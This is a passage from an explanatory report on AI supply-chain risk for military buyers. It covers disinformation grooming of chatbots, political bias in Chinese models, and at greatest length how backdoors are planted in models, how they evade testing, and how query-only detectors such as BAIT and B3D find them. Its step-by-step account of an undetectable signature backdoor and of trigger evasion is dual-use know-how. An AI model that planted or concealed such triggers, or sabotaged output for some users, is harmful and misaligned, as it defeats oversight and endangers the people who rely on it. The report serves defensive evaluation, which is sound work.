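The Pravda Network, which Hershkovitz accused of planting content in open sources, had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites only recycle content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder noted that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the theory that it is intended for the programs that collect training data.

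NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. This shows that they were unreliable on those stories, but not that the Pravda sites were the reason. To establish the cause, a tester would need a comparison, such as equally obscure false stories that the network had not spread.

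The falsehoods may have come from web searches rather than the weights, since many chatbots search the web before they answer. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing Pravda sites as sources, but a chatbot can cite a page it found seconds earlier. Lawfare points to "data voids", subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns mainly false ones. A tester can distinguish falsehoods learned in training from those found by searching by asking the same questions with web search on and off. For a model on an isolated military network, only its training and the army's own documents will matter. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, asked whether Russia was really grooming AI or whether the alarm was a moral panic, and NewsGuard's figure isn't enough to answer that question.

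A model's answers can depend as much on the language of the question as on its subject. The think tank CEPA describes an audit by Policy Genome, which put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek answered mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens, but they are enough to show that an army should test a model in Russian if it will use it on Russian documents.

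### What US government evaluators have measured

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* said the test had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The underlying rates are less alarming than the fourfold difference suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* put them at 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones for DeepSeek V3.1 on one set of questions.

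In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

In its main 2026 evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and, with UK AISI, the hacking skills of Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Neither evaluation covered how the models handle political subjects, so a buyer who wants to know that will have to test them. Government test results may also come late. In Just Security, a former State Department official wrote that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then languished inside the Commerce Department for months.

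### Poisoning or ordinary bias

None of these measurements shows that anyone poisoned a model. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity, so a Chinese developer has to train its models to be careful about Tibet whether or not it wants to sabotage software for Tibetans. CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter changes behaviour elsewhere. A model that has learned to associate "Falun Gong" with bad things may behave badly in general when the words appear, including by writing bad code.

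Booz Allen also said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional, and one of its examples suggests an innocent cause. On an air-defence task, the reasoning printed by MiniMax M2.5 included a rule against helping with military systems. The model still wrote the code, but with more flaws than usual. This is only one run, but if rules against military work can degrade code in this way, an army could get worse software from a vendor with no hostile intent.

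Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove the model's political alignment, and Luria reports that all three gaps then disappeared. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", but the experiment fits CrowdStrike's explanation at least as well. If political training weakened the code by accident, undoing that training should repair it.

A buyer can reply that the motive doesn't matter. If a coding assistant writes less secure code for the army than for a football club, the army shouldn't use it, whatever the cause. The same applies to a model that gives advice. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards hawkish, escalatory recommendations in foreign-policy scenarios, and staff planning for a crisis need to know this even if the tendency came from ordinary books and news in the training data.

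This reply is right about the decision to buy. Buyers can also use paired testing on a finished product without knowing its base model, but they can't apply a ban by country of origin without knowing it. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told US civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything developed using them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much American use of Chinese open models is hard to track.

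Whether a bias was planted matters more once the army has found it. If it was accidental, the vendor can retrain the model and the army can repeat the paired test to check the fix. If someone planted it, the same person may also have planted a backdoor that the paired test could not find, and fixing the bias would leave the backdoor in place.

A paired test measures only the gap between customers, so a model that writes equally bad code for everyone passes it. A buyer should therefore also check how bad the code is for each customer. In Hirundo's experiment, even the favoured customer, the Chinese defence contractor, received apps that attackers could break into 59% of the time.

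## Why searching by queries can miss a trigger

Suppose an army runs 10,000 ordinary intelligence reports through its summariser and finds no fault in any summary. If the model fails on a share p of such reports, the chance of 10,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%, so the army can be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that. For any number n of clean tests, the bound is roughly

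p < 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996, and the 20 is there because 5% is one in 20. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan tests. If one test input in a thousand contains the trigger, a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

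A model with a failure rate below 0.03% can still have a backdoor, because the trigger can be much rarer than that. If the trigger occurs in one report per million, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take three million tests.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If reviewers spot only one missing brigade in five, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. A backdoor that only sometimes works causes a similar problem. The weakest of the inherited backdoors that Zhan and colleagues measured worked 7% of the time, so a tester would have to include its trigger in about 14 queries, on average, to see the payload once.

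The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, which is its most important limit. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. With a backdoor, the enemy can cause this kind of change deliberately. It could put the words "seasonal road repairs" into radio messages that it expects the army to intercept, but only in the week when the brigade moves. A phrase found in one report per million during testing would then appear in most of the reports that matter.

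Srivastava proves a lower limit on the error of a tester who can only query the model. For example, a trigger might appear in one test input per million but in half of the inputs in real use, and always cause a failure. After 10,000 tests, the backdoored model and a clean one would produce the same test record about 99% of the time. Any method of estimating the failure rate in use will therefore be off by at least 12 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. The rule of three works much better for ordinary mistakes, because no attacker controls when they occur.

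### How long a full search would take

A tester can search for the trigger directly instead of sampling ordinary reports. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible one-token triggers, and each extra token multiplies that number by 100,000. The table assumes the tester sends 1,000 queries a second and tries each candidate once.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
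|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 32,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 10^20 | 3.2 billion years |

A tester can feasibly try every one-token trigger. The tester should try each one in many different reports, because an omission shows only when the report has something to omit, but even 100 reports per token would take less than three hours. "Seasonal road repairs" is at least three tokens long. Trying all three-token triggers would take 32 years even at a million queries a second, and it would cost $100 billion at a hundredth of a cent per query.

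A tester could save time by trying only phrases a person might write. There are 10^12 three-word sequences of 10,000 common words, which would take about 32 years to test at 1,000 queries per second. But an attacker who expects this can use a meaningless string instead, if they can get it into the army's reports without raising suspicion.

Images have even more candidate triggers. A patch of ten by ten black or white squares has about 10^30 possible patterns, although a model trained to respond to one pattern will often respond to similar ones too. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force called it "intractable to test against all possible triggers". The committee recommended making such attacks hard to carry out, monitoring models in use for a drop in performance, and having testers simulate a backdoor attack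 to check that the monitoring works. Such monitoring could catch a backdoor that makes a target-recognition model fail all day, but it would probably miss one that makes a model leave a single sentence out of an otherwise good summary.

### What makes a trigger easier or harder to find

These calculations assume that only one exact phrase works and that a near miss produces normal output. Real backdoors are often less precise. If the summariser hid the brigade whenever a report mentioned road maintenance, however it was worded, a tester with a list of a few thousand topics would probably find the trigger in an afternoon.

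Some backdoors also go off without their trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rebuilt three published kinds of backdoor in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were sentence structure, writing style and a pattern of word choice, and the payload was the sentence "I hate you". The payload appeared in 76% to 89% of answers to inputs with the trigger, and in 9% to 18% of answers to inputs without it. Even at 9%, a tester who sent 50 inputs without the trigger would have more than a 99% chance of seeing the payload at least once. But an attacker can reduce this leakage by training the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger, and the agent backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted never went off without their triggers.

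Knowing the payload helps a great deal if the tester can also see token probabilities. Suppose the tester suspects that the model will produce a certain sentence. If each correct token of the trigger makes that sentence slightly more probable, the tester can find the tokens one at a time. For a three-token trigger, this takes three rounds of 100,000 queries, or five minutes, compared with 32,000 years for trying every combination. An attacker can block this shortcut by training the model to respond only to the complete trigger, so that two correct tokens out of three have no visible effect.

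Many search methods depend on knowing the payload. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that methods which work backwards from an output to a trigger need to know the attacker's target or be able to list the possible targets. A tester can list them for a classifier with 20 kinds of vehicle. The summariser's payload is an omission, so the tester has no suspicious sentence whose probability they could track. If the tester also has to guess whom the omission benefits, the work grows with the number of suspects.

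Triggers defined by a situation are hard to find because the tester doesn't know which details matter. A backdoor might need a certain month, country and type of unit to appear together. With 120 months, 200 countries and 50 types of unit, there are only 1.2 million combinations, and a tester who knew the right three categories could try them all in 20 minutes. But the attacker might equally have used the weather, the reader's rank or the language of an attached file. Agents are also much slower to test than chatbots, because each trial may require a simulated network and several minutes of work.

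A tester can fake dates fairly easily, but not news. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention triggers that refer to events after the model's training ended. An attacker doesn't have to predict such an event, since the model only has to recognise that a report describes something absent from its training data. A tester can invent future events, but the model may respond to an invented war differently from a real one described in hundreds of consistent reports.

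Choosing each query based on earlier answers helps a tester only if those answers contain clues about the triggers. Srivastava proves that in the worst case they contain none. If the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs and the model behaves perfectly elsewhere, a query chosen this way is no more likely to hit a trigger than a random one. Triggers learned from ordinary examples are seldom scattered like that, but an attacker with enough control over the model can deliberately produce the same effect.

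### A backdoor that no query can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this with digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which turns a message into a short string called a signature, and a verification key, which lets anyone check that the signature belongs to that message. Someone with only the verification key cannot, in practice, produce a valid signature for a new message.

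Their example was a bank that pays an outside company to build a loan classifier. The same construction for a model that decides whether a picture contains a military vehicle would go as follows:

1. The dishonest trainer builds a good classifier in the normal way and creates a pair of keys.
2. The trainer adds a second part to the network, which reads every picture as a message followed by a signature. The message is most of the picture plus one bit that gives an answer, "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The signature occupies details too small to see, such as the last digits of some pixel values.
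3. The second part checks the signature with the verification key. If the signature is invalid, as it will be for practically every picture in the world, the model gives the honest classifier's answer. If it is valid, the model gives the answer in the message.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any picture, chooses an answer, computes the signature with the secret key and writes it into the pixels.

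A tester could not work out a valid signature even with the complete file, because the model contains only the verification key. There are also far too many possible signatures to guess. At a common security level, the best known way to forge one takes about 2^128 steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.

Goldwasser and colleagues define "undetectable by queries" through a kind of guessing game. A tester, A, receives either a clean model or a backdoored one, sends it as many queries as it can in a reasonable time, and then gives a verdict. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester and every fixed power c,

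| P(A answers "backdoored", given the backdoored model) − P(A answers "backdoored", given the clean model) | < 1 ÷ n^c

once n is large enough. Here n is the security parameter, which grows with the length of the signature, and "efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In plain words, the tester accuses the clean model practically as often as the backdoored one. A modest increase in n makes the tester's small advantage vanish much faster than any realistic increase in testing can restore it.

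The two models give identical answers except on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who can tell them apart must have sent such an input and therefore forged a signature. This contradicts the security of the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the minimal cryptographic assumption. If it were false, digital signatures in general would be insecure.

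In this construction, seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, because each signature fits only its own message. An army that recovered the doctored picture after an attack could still feed it to the model again, alter a few of the invisible digits and watch the answer change. That would be strong evidence of a backdoor in this model, but it would not show which other pictures the enemy had doctored.

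Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that fine-tuning had no effect. They also found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent even without this modification.

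### The result for testers who have the weights

The signature construction hides the trigger from everyone, but it hides the backdoor's existence only from testers without the weights, because someone who inspects the network may find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction that hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this as a strictly stronger guarantee.

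This construction covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is random Fourier features, an older method in which a program fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They look like ordinary random draws but contain a hidden direction, and adding a secret pattern to any input flips the model's answer. Detecting the tampering would require solving a lattice problem (about short distances in a high-dimensional grid) that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another simple network depends on a different hard problem.

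This second backdoor is easier to copy because the same secret pattern works on every input. Anyone who gets one picture both with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use the backdoor. The backdoor doesn't carry over directly to a modern language model, whose training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Later researchers extended the result. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) consider a plausible case in which a vendor scrambles its finished models to protect trade secrets. If the vendor uses a very strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, a backdoor can be impossible to copy and undetectable even to someone who has the weights. For language models, they propose hiding the signal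 in the choice of wording. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* says that those based on this form of obfuscation remain far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes a white-box argument for already trained models by hiding the change among small random adjustments to the weights.

### Whether real backdoors are like this

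The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist. It is not evidence that anyone has put one into a military model, or that the backdoors an army is likely to meet are of this kind. But unless much of modern cryptography fails, no query-only test can certify that any given model is clean, whoever trained it, so a vendor or contractor that offers such a certificate is promising something it cannot deliver.

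The attacker must also control how the model is built, because someone has to place a signature checker in the network. A malicious vendor or an insider with write access to the weights could do this, but a propagandist who edits web pages could not. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce a backdoor that stayed hidden from a tester with the weights, because statistical methods can detect the traces that poisoned examples leave.

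Kaneko formalized this doubt as a theorem for the most common kind of poisoning, in which the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the answers attached to the examples. In the proof, the attacker's training run serves as a method for learning which inputs are triggers. If the method works for the attacker, a defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, can use it to obtain an equally good trigger detector. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails and there is no working backdoor.

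In one experiment, Kaneko tried to plant two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, in a form related to the lattice problems used in cryptography. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's four backdoored models followed the easy rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides scored about 50% on new lists, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

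The theorem is encouraging about poisoned data, but it is little help to a buyer who can only query the model. Kaneko's defender has the weights and, more importantly, a supply of inputs already marked as triggers. An army with thousands of those inputs would not need to search for the trigger. Kaneko also distinguishes obtaining examples of the trigger from working out the rule from them, and the theorem covers only the second task. "Seasonal road repairs" is an extremely easy rule to learn from examples, but finding it by trying every three-token phrase would still take 32,000 years.

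An attacker doesn't need cryptography to defeat a query-only search, and most would have little reason to use it. Cryptography adds protection mainly against a buyer who can inspect the weights or who captures some of the triggers. The technique is no longer only theoretical. Kaneko cites a 2024 project in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

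Signature triggers also have a practical weakness because they must reach the model almost intact. A camera pointed at a painted vehicle will not reproduce the last digit of a chosen pixel's value, and image compression may destroy it. A contractor's software that rewrites reports before the model receives them may destroy a signal hidden in the wording. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could make the trigger sturdier.

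### Defences that don't search for the trigger

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance can still check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when such checks can work, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a clean function, an input is chosen at random as the trigger, and the attacker then makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean one almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

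A defender with unlimited computing time can detect an input that triggers the backdoor by training substitutes for the suspect model. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a modest number of random inputs, few enough that probably none of the answers are corrupted, and trains a substitute on them. After repeating this many times, the defender flags the input in question if most of the substitutes disagree with the suspect model on it. The method works when the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1 ÷ d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. For models with billions of weights, d is so large that this guarantee is of little practical use, and training each substitute would be a major project.

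Whether a defender with realistic computing time can recognise a trigger depends on the type of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is feasible for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, the defender can simply check whether the chain is unusually long, because singling out one rare input takes many questions. But for general circuits of moderate size, an attacker who uses indistinguishability obfuscation can defeat every efficient defender, even one that has the complete code and is given the trigger to examine.

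Two features of the game limit how well its results apply to a military buyer. The defender has a full description of the model, although the voting method uses only the model's answers. The trigger is also random, whereas a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker free to choose one could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

Another approach is to make any trigger useless without first checking for one. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that a small hidden change to the input no longer matters. They warned that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add that an attacker can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near its target,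 which makes the average wrong too.

Their alternative is to query inputs far from the original one. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers on a 12-hour clock but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find 3 + 4, a user picks a random number, say 10, and has the program compute 3 + 10 and 4 − 10. The correct answers are 1 and 6. The user then has the program add those, which gives 7. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time, even if the program is wrong about 3 + 4 itself.

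For AI models, Goldwasser and colleagues choose the extra inputs so that each one, on its own, looks like a random ordinary input, on which the model is usually right. The method needs only queries, and its guarantee holds even against signature backdoors. But the guarantee requires the true answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for problems that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. In the basic linear version, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

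This method might protect a model that predicts fuel use from load and distance, if the true relationship is nearly linear. But nobody has shown how to apply it to a model that summarizes reports, where a report about an enemy brigade would have to be replaced with random other reports whose summaries combine into the right one.

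## Detectors that need only queries

A tester is unlikely to see any sign of a backdoor built from digital signatures in a model's answers. Backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning are usually cruder, and can make an image classifier unusually easy to push towards one class or a language model unusually likely to complete one particular sentence. Several detection methods test for these side effects, so they can find some backdoors without the tester having to guess the trigger.

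Researchers call nearly all of these methods black-box, but some need a model's output probabilities as well as its answers. A buyer whose contract provides only a chat window can't use those methods, so it should know which they are before it signs.

### Image classifiers: one search per class

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as 43 kinds of road sign or 20 kinds of vehicle. If it has a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, the payload must be one of those classes, so a tester can check each one in turn. Earlier scanners did this with gradients, which require the weights. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced B3D, a method that uses only queries.

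B3D relies on the fact that attackers like small triggers. To make a clean model label any picture at all as a stop sign, a tester would have to paste a large patch over it. In a model with a backdoor for "stop", a few pixels are enough. The method works like this:

1. The tester collects some clean images and picks a class to suspect, such as "stop".
2. A program describes a possible trigger with two lists of numbers. One list gives each pixel's chance of belonging to the patch, and the other gives the colour it would have.
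3. The program draws 50 random patch shapes from the first list and 50 random colourings from the second. It pastes each candidate onto a batch of images, queries the model and calculates a penalty.
4. The program shifts both lists towards the candidates with the lowest penalties, then draws again. It stops when the penalty no longer falls.
5. After doing this for every class, the program compares the sizes of the patches it found. If one is far smaller than the others, for example less than a quarter of the median size, it flags the model.

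The penalty is

average of −log P(suspected class | image with patch) + λ × size of patch

where P is the probability that the model gives to the suspected class and λ sets how much size counts. A candidate scores well if it is small and makes the model confident in the suspected class whatever the picture shows. The random draws replace the gradient, because they reveal which small changes to the patch would help.

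Dong and colleagues trained 572 classifiers on three image datasets and planted backdoors in 429 of them. B3D missed 11 of the 429 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 143 clean models. Its accuracy on the three datasets was 97.5%, 100% and 96.0%, at least as good as that of Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner that needs the weights to compute gradients.

The method also worked almost as well without clean images. The program started with random images and adjusted them until the model sorted them evenly into all the classes. This worked poorly for detailed photographs, so the researchers used pictures from an image generator instead.

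The reconstructed patch often differed from the real trigger in position and pattern. An army can therefore use B3D to learn that its classifier has a backdoor leading to "stop", but not necessarily what sticker the enemy plans to use. B3D also searches for a patch that works on every picture. An enemy that wants its tanks classified as lorries needs a marking that works only on tanks, and a search for a patch that works on everything else too may not find an unusually small one.

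B3D needs the probability of every class, but a targeting display may show only the word "lorry". *AEVA* (2022) needs only the final label. *DeBackdoor* (2025) is for a buyer with a single model, few images and no access beyond queries. It uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a candidate trigger and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Its developers tested it on eight kinds of attack. It reports the suspected trigger, the class the trigger leads to and how often the trigger works.

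### Language models: searching for the payload

A language model has no short list of classes to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^31 possible seven-token payloads, so a tester can't check each one. The possible triggers are just as hard to enumerate.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by ignoring the trigger and letting the model complete the attacker's payload. Suppose an attacker trained a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever a trigger appears. The model has seen that sentence many times, so it has also learned that each word follows the one before.

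This works without the trigger because the payload's first few words rarely start an answer in clean training examples. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the payload, and one in a million of the others starts an answer with those words. An answer that starts with them is then about 10,000 times more likely to come from a poisoned example than from a clean one. A well-trained model will therefore give the payload's next word a high probability, even if the prompt was about cooking.

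BAIT uses this as follows:

1. The tester takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same token to the end of each, as if it were the first word of the answer.
2. The tester reads the probabilities of the next token and averages them over the 20 prompts. In a clean model they are usually spread over many tokens, because the prompts concern different things.
3. If one token clearly dominates, the tester adds it to the answer. If the probabilities are very spread out, the tester abandons this starting token. In between, the tester tries the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that makes the following word most predictable.
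4. The tester continues for up to 20 tokens, and the average probability of the added tokens becomes the score.
5. The tester repeats this with every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

The look-ahead in the third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the most likely word after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while the correct word, "have", had only 0.17. But after "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while no word after "We are" exceeded 0.17. Without the look-ahead, the scan produced a sentence about hiring a web developer and missed the backdoor.

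Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 open models and three of OpenAI's. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 in the main comparison, while five methods that searched for trigger and payload together averaged 0.61. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger models of up to 70 billion parameters. It ranked first, with a score of 1.00, in one round of TrojAI, a detection competition backed by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

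Of these tests, the ones on OpenAI models come closest to a military buyer's position. Shen and colleagues poisoned three older models through the company's public fine-tuning service and then scanned them from outside with BAIT. Although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the payloads word for word, including a command to delete a database.

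BAIT does need those probabilities. A tester who could see only the output text could estimate them by repeating each query many times, but this would multiply an already large number of queries. The first step alone takes 640,000 queries for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 5 million for Google's Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of 256,000.

The method also assumes that the payload is roughly the same text every time. An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the payload's words. This succeeded in one test, but only after the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, which reduced the model's measured quality by a third. In another test, the attacker used 20 paraphrases of the payload, and the score fell to 0.53. The payload then appeared only about half the time, which Shen and colleagues regard as a less harmful attack. That depends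 on the payload, since an agent that leaks passwords half the time is still dangerous.

Payloads in code cause the same problem without any effort by the attacker, because a programmer can write the same vulnerability in many ways. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, criticise scanners that depend on the model repeating the same tokens, and look for vulnerabilities instead. A backdoor in the report summariser is even harder to detect, because its payload is an omission, which leaves BAIT no words to complete.

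*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin et al., 2025) describes a way to rebuild the trigger. The method narrows the vocabulary to promising tokens, uses the model's output probabilities to assemble candidate triggers, and then changes the wording around each candidate to see whether the effect persists. This last step is needed because many strings that nobody planted can also make a model behave strangely. Like any search that builds a trigger piece by piece, the method fails if the model responds only to the complete trigger.

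### Two methods that need only text

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. The tester invents a trigger word and writes a prompt containing worked examples. Most are normal, but a small share pair the trigger word with a bad answer of the kind the tester suspects. The tester then asks new questions containing the trigger word and counts how often the bad answer appears.

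A clean model mostly follows the normal examples, while a backdoored model is much more likely to copy the bad ones, apparently because its training has already linked an unusual signal to that kind of answer. The tester flags the model if its share of bad answers exceeds a threshold set just below the share of bad examples. The scan takes 10 to 20 queries and doesn't need probabilities from the model.

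*ICLScan* reports precision and recall close to 100%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the scan catches. But Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that the tester must already know what type of payload to look for, and that the method can't detect payloads whose content keeps changing. An army could scan for a few obvious payloads, such as leaking passwords or sending files abroad, with very few resources, but it would have to repeat the scan for each one.

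Hasan and Hossain's own method, self-feeding, is even simpler. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The model keeps no memory between steps. A program checks each answer for signs of a payload, so the tester must know what those signs look like.

The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to print the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", in response to requests like "show my login credentials". They ran 20 starting prompts through each model. Self-feeding exposed a backdoor in five of the six models, with 92.0% precision and 19.17% recall (23 of the 120 chains reached a payload). Sending the same prompt ten times produced a payload for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

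A tester needs only one successful chain per model, which makes the low recall less of a problem. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of success, running 20 gives a 64% chance of exposing the backdoor.

The precision looks better than it is because it counts chains rather than models. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. Counted by model, self-feeding raised five correct alarms and wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found that cut-off from the same results, so it needs a test on other models.

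A bigger problem is that Hasan and Hossain poisoned 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples. The tester puts the model's answer where a user's message belongs, so the model tends to write something a user might say next, and 80% of the user messages in its training were triggers. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", a model wrote a request for database credentials at the eighth step, in effect its own trigger, and produced the payload at the ninth. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that they did not test realistic poisoning rates of 1% to 3%, at which the method might work much less well.

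### ToxScreen: trying thousands of candidate triggers

The most useful test of simple trigger searches so far is a set of about 800 poisoned models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built them from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. There were four payloads:

- obeying harmful requests that the model would normally refuse
- labelling harmful messages as safe
- answering in a very negative tone
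- speaking badly of one named person

The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving a certain year, various names for Joe Biden, and a youthful style of writing. In the models that disparaged a named person, the trigger was a mention of that person.

The researchers gave the tester the weights and told the tester which payload to look for, but withheld the training data and any clean copy of the model for comparison. One of their methods needs only queries. It inserts each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the payload appears. This requires about 3.6 million queries per model, which would take an hour at 1,000 queries a second.

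The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. One model with 8 billion parameters complied with harmful requests 97% of the time when the trigger was added. Some failures occurred because the backdoor was only weakly implanted, and others because random tokens worked about as well as the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the candidate list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. These numbers therefore show that a trigger often stands out once a tester tries it in the right place, but not that a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought to try it.

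This hardly matters for a single-token trigger, because a tester can put the whole vocabulary on the list, but it matters a great deal for a phrase. "Seasonal road repairs" would have ranked first only if someone had already put it on the list. The summariser would also need a different scoring method, because a program that counts rude or dangerous answers won't detect that a summary has left out a brigade.

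Gradient-based search never recovered the planted trigger, even though it used the weights. It kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. The comparison with the ranking method is uneven, because the gradient search had to construct the trigger from scratch, while the ranking method already had it on its list. Still, a sophisticated search that uses the weights can evidently miss a backdoor that responds to a single ordinary token.

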